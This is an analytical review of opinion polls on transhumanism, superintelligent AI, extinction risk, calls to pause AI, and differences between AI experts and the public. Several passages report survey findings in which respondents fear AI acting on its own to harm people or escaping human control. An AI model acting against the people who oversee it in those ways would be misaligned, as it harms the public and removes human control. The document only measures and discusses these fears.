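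Bainbridge's figures can't show how strongly belief in God is linked to views on uploading among the public. He gave the questionnaire first to people at a transhumanist conference and then to students, many of them at religious colleges. Combining such different groups can create a link by itself. Suppose 80% of 100 transhumanists approve of uploading and 10% are certain God exists, while 10% of 300 students approve and 80% are certain. Even if belief makes no difference within either group, 13% of the believers in the combined sample will approve, compared with 52% of the rest. Bainbridge said that the 435 respondents were not a random sample.

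Pew's probability samples confirm the link between religiosity and attitudes toward brain chips and gene editing, but they give less support to the theory that religions mainly fear competition over death. If that theory were right, faith should matter most for life extension. Yet Pew Research Center's *Americans are wary of enhancements that could enable them to live longer* reports that in 2013 weekly worshippers were almost as likely as people who rarely or never attend to want treatment to reach 120. The 3-point gap could easily have been due to chance, even if each of those groups had been half the sample.

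The 2013 result isn't conclusive. Living to 120 is far from immortality, so a believer could want it and still hope for heaven. Ethnicity may also have hidden an effect of religion. Black Protestants were among the most likely to think longer lives would be good for society (54%), while only 34% of white evangelicals agreed. In 2021, when Pew Research Center used its fuller measure of religious commitment, highly religious people were about 15 to 20 percentage points less likely to be excited about each of six enhancement goals, including life extension.

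Experiments on mind uploading suggest that some of the resistance has little to do with religion. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues had volunteers read about a scientist who transfers his mind out of his body. People who knew a lot of science fiction tended to approve, while those who cared strongly about moral purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn him. A sense that the body should be kept pure could explain why half of the least religious Americans also think brain chips cross a line. But the researchers measured these traits rather than changing them, so the study can't show that reading science fiction makes people more approving.

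### Do people accept the parts but reject the whole?

Pew's questions describe technologies without naming transhumanism, so they don't measure how many people know the word. Probably few do, since 54% of Americans in 2013 had heard nothing about the possibility of living much longer, one of the movement's main aims. A survey to measure this would have to ask people what the word means, because some respondents will claim to recognise almost any term.

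Few people seem to want every kind of enhancement. In Pew's surveys, 48% wanted gene editing to protect their baby's health, 38% wanted treatment to live to 120 and 20% wanted a brain chip. At most 20% could want all three, and about 4% would if the three wishes were unrelated (0.48 × 0.38 × 0.20). The true figure is probably in between, because people who like one enhancement tend to like others. Among members of the World Transhumanist Association, by contrast, 80% said it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years.

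Whether the public rejects transhumanism also depends on which version people hear about. Bostrom says the aim is to make enhancements safely available to everyone, and many Americans would agree that they should be safe and available to all. In 2013, 79% said that everyone who wanted life-extending treatment should be able to get it, but they doubted that this would happen. In 2021, 78% expected brain chips to come into use before anyone fully understood their health effects, and 57% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. Showing that an enhancement was safe and cheap would address these concerns, but not the objections of people who think that going far beyond human abilities is wrong in itself.

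## What does the public think of superintelligent AI?

Most American voters oppose building superintelligence, and most American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Both majorities seem fairly new. In 2018, about as many Americans supported developing very capable machines as opposed it, and they rated harm from AI as one of the lesser dangers of the coming decade.

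### Divided opinion in 2018

In *Artificial Intelligence*, published by Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person. Developing HLMI was supported by 31% and opposed by 27%, while 29% did neither and 12% didn't know. But more expected HLMI to harm humanity in the long run (34%) than to do good (26%). The 34% included the 12% of respondents who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

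Respondents also expected high-level machine intelligence soon. The median estimate in the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* was a 54% chance by 2028. Yet they rated harm from AI in the next ten years as less likely and less damaging than most of the other global risks on a list of 15, which included cyber attacks and extreme weather.

Perhaps respondents thought the danger would come some time after the machines, but many were probably guessing. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* notes that, taken literally, the average answers implied that about eight of the 15 risks would occur within a decade. It suggests that people tended to choose the middle option, 40–60%. The 54% for HLMI seems to reflect the same habit, so it is weak evidence that Americans had a considered forecast.

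### Extinction

By September 2026 the subject was in the news. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and Amodei had called on the top American AI companies to slow down together. Landymore (2026) adds in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Musk and Altman endorsed the call.

Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses the combined total of 63%, which other outlets rounded up to two thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

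It is odd that 17% of a country's people think their own destruction is almost certain. The question apparently used the word "could", so some of them may have meant that AI would almost certainly be *able* to destroy humanity.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll also released that month, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

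Quinnipiac's total of 73% could be ten points above Politico's 63% without more people expecting a disaster, because someone who puts the risk at 2% can be somewhat concerned about it and still call it very small. The two polls agree much more closely at the ends of their scales. In Politico's poll, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain and 22% dismissed it, while in Quinnipiac's, 38% were very concerned and 25% dismissed it. So a little more than a third of Americans take the threat very seriously and about a quarter dismiss it. Most of the others gave middling answers, which headline writers can count with either group.

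Neither result is comparable with the 12% in 2018. People in that survey, as in the Terasem survey, had to choose one outcome, so the 12% leaves out those who thought extinction was a real danger but not the most likely outcome. In Politico's 2026 poll, they could have said that the risk was significant.

Many people who fear a catastrophe worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI rebelling. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Much of the public's fear would therefore remain even if developers could prove that their systems always followed instructions.

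### Slow down, pause or stop?

Large majorities want AI to develop more slowly or more carefully. How many want it to stop depends heavily on the other answers available.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% of 1,000 registered voters thought people would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. The survey, which the communications firm Bryson Gillette ran at the end of September, defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters on the subject, and *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) presents one that Blue Rose Research ran in November.

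| Poll | What people had to choose or judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
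| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Blue Rose, November 2026 | Pushing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would |

Quinnipiac's proposed halt was the mildest, since it would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, but the fewest people chose it. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option. In the Politico and Blue Rose polls, people who wanted slower progress had to choose between stopping and continuing. The samples and dates differ too, but they probably can't explain the 28-point gap between Quinnipiac and Blue Rose. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

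Campaigners and AI companies could truthfully make opposite claims about whether most Americans would stop AI, but both would have to accept that about three quarters of those Quinnipiac polled (30% + 47%) wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

Most people also say they would put safety ahead of faster AI development. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports from the same poll that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% said the reverse. But these questions don't specify what people would give up, and "slower development" is easier to accept than a later cancer drug or a Chinese lead in weapons.

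Leaving out "not sure" also changes the results, but not always as expected. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports results from February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports results from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, also a probability sample, conducted from 24 to 28 September.

| Pace of AI | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
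|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | – |

If Pew's undecided respondents had been made to choose and had split like everyone else, "too fast" would have risen to 75% (63/84). AP-NORC's respondents apparently had no undecided option, but the extra answers appear under "about right" and "too slow". Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between the polls, but a simpler explanation is that people without a settled view tend to say things are fine as they are. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, a higher share, 71%, said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

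### Futures that enthusiasts call good

Most of these questions are about AI going wrong, but Blue Rose asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about outcomes that AI companies describe as success. The table gives Teslo's summary of each question, not the wording respondents read.

| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
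| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

In a Blue Rose survey, 67% of respondents viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The two questions are nearly the same, and both figures come from the same survey, so the difference must come mostly from the wording. Perhaps some people dislike the prospect but would put up with it.

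The 45% who said that no superintelligence should exist is the more informative figure. If the same people answered every item, at least 14% of the sample (59 − 45) wouldn't want to live under a superintelligence but didn't say that none should exist. Some of them may have been undecided, and others may want a superintelligence that works for people without governing them, roughly like the AI Karnofsky described in 2011, which would only answer questions.

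A world without work appealed to 20% of respondents, and 15% were unsure. Teslo compares this with the 23% who told Pew that they wanted the United States to take over Greenland. But "a world without work" can mean leisure or unemployment. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and whose main worry about AI is losing jobs, including his own. Teslo also describes an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, said that AI would leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on welfare, and that people should be angry with its developers.

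Blue Rose had earlier asked 12,000 Americans what they would want in a world where robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that they wanted the gains shared broadly and equally. Some of the 65% may therefore object more to losing their wages than to losing their jobs. Repeating the question with a guaranteed income included would show how many do.

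Someone could oppose legal rights for AI, as most of the public does, and still agree with the 81% of respondents to the World Transhumanist Association's surveys who said their ethics covered all sentient beings, including artificial ones. The association asked about machines that feel, while "AI" in 2026 includes chatbots that many people assume feel nothing. Legal rights also aren't limited to beings that feel, since companies have them. Some people who opposed legal rights for AI may have objected to it owning property or suing, not to protecting it from cruelty.

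Teslo concludes that Americans reject "AI gone right", at least in its effects on work and society, and that developers are asking them to accept a risk of extinction in return for a future they don't want. The first claim is well supported if the questions were fair. The second needs more evidence, because the questions describe what people would give up but not what they would get. The futures Kurzweil and More hope for include cures and much longer lives, and two thirds of voters in the 2022 poll said they would take safe anti-ageing drugs. CBS also found optimism about scientific advances from AI. Someone who refuses to be governed by a superintelligence might be less sure if it could end cancer.

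Teslo thinks people sense that they would lose the influence they now have through their work and institutions. That would explain why 68% want humans to make all major decisions, but a simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that people don't trust whoever would be in charge of the machines. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### How firm are these opinions?

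More voters lack an opinion on which party would handle AI better than on other issues, which suggests that their views on AI are still forming. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) asked registered voters which party would handle seven issues better. On AI, 16% had no opinion, compared with 4–6% on the other six issues.

The answers also varied greatly with the wording. Quinnipiac's voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%, and 13% volunteered that there was no difference. In AP-NORC's poll, taken at about the same time, the Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, and 39% said that neither party could be trusted. The lead was probably smaller because AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer.

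Opinions about the danger look firmer. Trump has dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity, but 60% of his voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's told Politico's pollster that the risk was at least moderate. People often adopt their party leader's view on subjects they have hardly thought about, but many of Trump's voters have not adopted his on this one. Support for regulation is also steady. In June the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared mandatory safety standards with various alternatives, and voters preferred the standards every time.

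The Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs people before asking for their opinions. Its questionnaire describes some experts' fear that AI could escape human control and do massive harm, and then the views of experts who disagree. This briefing makes the answers a better guide to what people would think after a long public debate, but a worse guide to what they think now.

People can hold firm opinions about AI without feeling strong emotions about it. Politico's pollster asked about risk, not terror, although Landymore's headline described most Americans as "terrified". When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 citizens choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned".

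People are very concerned about losing control of AI, but no more than they are about their jobs. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, but the lower ratings for innovation and competing with China show that they weren't calling everything important.

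### Who asks the questions

A sponsor decides which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) states that the university pays for all its polls. AP-NORC, CBS and Politico want news, so they have reason to prefer striking results but not to favour a policy. The AI Policy Institute wants AI regulated, and its poll found support for regulation among voters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults.

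Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), which reports a survey from March 2026, argues that voters see AI as one more way for the elite to rig the economy. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that the report leads with the 69% of respondents who thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful" and buries the more balanced result that 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. Blue Rose also measured how far voters moved towards Democrats after seeing a political advertisement that contained the baseless forecast that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

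The complaint about the advertisement is fair, and it is a reason to check Blue Rose's wording closely, including in the November poll, which Teslo presents as the firm's own work. The complaint about the headline is weaker because the two questions were about different things. ITIF calls superintelligence a "science-fiction hypothetical" and treats only the other result as real public sentiment. But if the same people answered both questions, at least 13% (69 + 44 − 100) were optimistic about AI and also thought that a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful.

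### Change over time

Repeated polling shows that Americans have grown more negative about AI in general. In April 2025, 44% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By March 2026 the share had risen to 55%, as Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported, and in September it was 53%. The main shift therefore came before September's alarming news, which had little effect on this answer.

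Gallup's figures are lower than Quinnipiac's but moved in the same direction. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year before, after two years of improving attitudes. The difference between the polls may be partly due to wording, since Gallup asks what AI does and Quinnipiac asks what it will do in people's own lives. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, though Gallup (2026) notes it was still above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

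Using AI more has not made people view it more favorably. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between the Quinnipiac University Poll's two spring surveys (2026), while opinion of AI worsened. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all Americans. The share who were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

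Opposition to superintelligence itself has probably grown too, but the size of the change is uncertain. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 31% of respondents supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27% opposed it. In 2026, 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Many people in the 2018 survey chose a neutral answer. Among those who took a side, 47% were opposed, so the neutral answer could account for about 20 points of the 31-point increase. The rest could reflect a real change of mind, the mention of companies, or the newer definition, since a machine that excels at strategy and persuasion sounds more dangerous than one that is good at most jobs.

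### Outside the United States

Almost all of this evidence is American. Zhang and Dafoe made one direct comparison with Europe by asking Americans whether robots and AI "require careful management", a question from a 2017 European Union survey. In the EU 88% agreed and 7% disagreed, compared with 82% and 6% in the US. Agreement was lower in the US partly because more people said they didn't know. Few people would oppose careful management of any technology, so we can't tell from the answers whether Europeans would be more willing than Americans to live alongside a superintelligence. It would be much more revealing to ask Blue Rose's questions in countries such as Japan, where Geraci thinks religion has made people more comfortable with robots.

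## Where do researchers and the public differ?

AI researchers expect much more good from AI than the public does, but both groups fear many of the same harms. These findings come from a few studies that used the same or nearly the same questions for both groups. Separate polls can't show how far apart the groups are, because their questions differ.

### Machines that feel

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 American adults chosen to match the population on sex, age, ethnicity and politics. In May 2024, they asked both groups when AI would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel things from a single point of view.

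The two groups' forecasts were very similar. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that such AI already existed, a 25% chance by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. The means for 2100 were even closer, at 61% and 58%, and the difference could easily be chance. Within each group, the answers for 2100 had a standard deviation of about 35 points. Because researchers disagreed with one another far more than with the public, the similarity between the groups is weak evidence that either is right.

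On average, the public gave a 37% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, while researchers gave 29%. Most of the public also thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Most researchers didn't think it was necessary for any of the tasks listed.

The two groups disagreed most about what to do.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers who agreed | Public who agreed |
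|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should never build it | 17% | 41% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |
| It should have "computing rights", such as access to energy | 35% | 49% |

Part of the dispute over regulation is about timing, since 78% of researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems. The statement about safeguards didn't specify whether they would protect people or the AI, so the 85% figure doesn't show that the public worries about machines suffering.

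Researchers and the public hardly differed on moral status. The median respondent in each group wanted to be about two-thirds sure that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. Both groups were split over protecting such a system's welfare for its own sake, and both gave little support to political rights such as voting. The main difference was over computing rights, which the public supported more than researchers did. Someone can consistently oppose creating such a system and still think that nobody should cut off its power once it exists.

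Other experts have tried to predict what the public will believe about digital minds, meaning computers with subjective experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, and asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of its creation, but to underestimate how much those minds could suffer or flourish. They also expected moderate support for protecting digital minds from harm and limited support for giving them full civil rights.

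The last two guesses fit what Americans told Dreksler and colleagues. The forecast about belief is harder to judge, because nobody knows how these machines would behave or what their makers would say about them. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the group probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously. Such people may overestimate how readily others will agree with them.

### Benefits, jobs and regulation

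*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from Pew Research Center, is the largest American comparison. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed a probability sample of 5,410 adults, along with 1,013 experts who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Only 12% of the experts on its list took part. Most of the questions in the table were about the next 20 years.

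| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
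| Government regulation of AI will not go far enough | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were calmer than the public about jobs, but not because they thought AI was less capable. According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Experts were also more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for lawyers, but less likely to expect losses among teachers and doctors.

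British evidence shows a similar pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey of researchers reused some questions from surveys of the British public the year before. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is less exact than in the American studies because the researchers came from 92 countries, though those working in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest.

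O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey by Luye Bao and others that grouped 2,352 AI scientists and members of the public by how they saw risks and benefits. Of the scientists, 41% saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. In total, about 62% of scientists expected large benefits, compared with 26% of the public.

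### Facts and values

Some of these gaps are about facts. By the 2040s, a count of truck drivers should show which group was right. Others are largely about values, such as whether developers should ever build a machine that feels. Pew's question about a "positive effect" involves both, because two people who expect the same future may disagree about whether it is good.

People's views on what AI developers should do also depend on what they expect to happen. The public was 13 points more likely than researchers to think that AI with subjective experience would be especially dangerous, and 24 points more likely to say that developers should never build it. Even if everyone who thought it especially dangerous opposed building it, and nobody else did, the difference in belief would account for only 13 of the 24 points. At least 11 points must come from something else, such as a lower tolerance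 for risk, a belief that the danger is greater, or a feeling that creating such a being is wrong.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, with those of 1,100 members of the German public. Each person read 15 of 71 short descriptions of what AI might do within ten years and rated them separately for likelihood, risk, usefulness and whether the outcome would be good or bad. The two groups agreed somewhat more about how good the outcomes would be (a correlation of 0.86 between their average ratings) than about how likely they were (0.73).

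Despite the high correlation, the public rated the outcomes as worse on average than experts did. A given increase in perceived risk also lowered the public's overall opinion of AI nearly twice as much as the experts'. This looks like a difference in values, although people may also give risk more weight when they trust the developers less.

The ratings below run from −100 (it won't happen, or it would be bad) to +100 (it will happen, or it would be good).

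| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Good or bad: experts | Good or bad: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 | −4 | −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | −23 | −37 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

The public thought superhuman AI was more likely than the experts did, and liked the idea less. The last row is a reason for caution, though, because it is hard to believe that ordinary Germans mind the end of humanity only half as much as academics do. More likely, some of them answered carelessly or stayed near the middle of every scale, as many Americans seem to have done when they rated global risks in 2018. Such answers would also make unlikely disasters look more probable. The experts' figures are rough too, since only about 25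 experts rated each description (119 × 15 ÷ 71).

### Would knowing more close the gap?

Researchers often blame the gap on the public's ignorance. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey as O'Donovan's, calls this explanation a "deficit model" of the public. Modhvadia, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told *Communications of the ACM* that people have nuanced views about AI's effects on society that don't depend on technical knowledge.

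Experts' knowledge of AI probably explains some of their forecasts. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, another chapter of the Pew report, 51% of experts thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers do, compared with 19% of the public. People who have followed the technology closely have good reason to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers.

Some apparent disagreements also arise because the public is more likely to answer "don't know". In the British comparison, 37% of the public wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on people's text or images, compared with 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers. But 25% of the public didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. Without the "don't knows", the figures are about 49% for the public, 49% for university researchers and 45% for industry researchers, so the gap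 mostly disappears.

Pew found that 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them more than harm them. Excluding people who were unsure raises the figures to 84% and 36%, which narrows the gap only from 52 points to 48.

Learning more about AI doesn't reliably make people more positive about it. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. All of them worked on AI or related subjects, so a lack of basic knowledge can't easily explain the 27-point difference.

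### Personal stake

Researchers earn their living from AI, and three quarters of the experts Pew Research Center surveyed expected to benefit from it personally. If self-interest explains their optimism, experts at companies should be much more positive about AI than those at universities. Pew reports figures for both groups.

| Opinion | Company experts | University experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
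| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 63% | 55% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 54% | 45% | 11% |
| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | 59% |

University experts trusted companies about as much as the public did, while company experts trusted them more. Self-interest could explain this difference, though people who distrust companies may also avoid working for them. The two groups of experts differed by only eight points on the country's future, and university experts were still 38 points more positive than the public.

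This test is incomplete, because university researchers also depend on AI for grants and careers. However, many experts didn't think jobs close to their own were safe. McClain and colleagues report that about half or more expected fewer software engineers. In O'Donovan's survey, researchers in companies were slightly more likely than others to name job losses as their main worry (9% against 7%) and more likely to name hype (7% against 4%), although hype can help their employers raise money.

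British employers also have a stake in AI, since it could lower their wage bills. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 48% of employers thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, compared with 17% of the public. Self-interest could explain this gap, but employers also know more about their own hiring plans. They were nearly as worried as workers about the economic effects of job losses (64% against 69%).

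### Who becomes an AI researcher

Pew's experts were 74% men and 21% women, and men are more positive about AI than women among both experts and the public. If half of the experts had been women, about 50% of the experts would have expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, instead of 56%. Even so, 36% of the women experts expected a positive effect, compared with 22% of men in the public.

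Ethnicity may matter about as much. Half of the experts were Asian, and 31% of Asian adults in the public sample expected a positive effect, compared with 15% of white adults. If the public sample had the experts' ethnic mix, its figure would rise from 17% to about 24%. If the two corrections are independent, together they reduce the gap by about a third, from 39 points to roughly 25. The estimate is rough, partly because the figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers. Education may explain some of the rest, since 86% of the experts had postgraduate education.

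People who expect AI to do more harm than good are also less likely to spend a career building it, so the field could be optimistic even if working in it changed nobody's mind. The experts' ages offer a weak test of this. If years of work on AI made people more hopeful, older experts should be the most positive, but 57% of those under 30 expected a positive effect, compared with 54% of those aged 45 and over. Many experts were probably already optimistic when they entered the field. However, older people are also somewhat less positive among the public, which could hide a small effect of experience.
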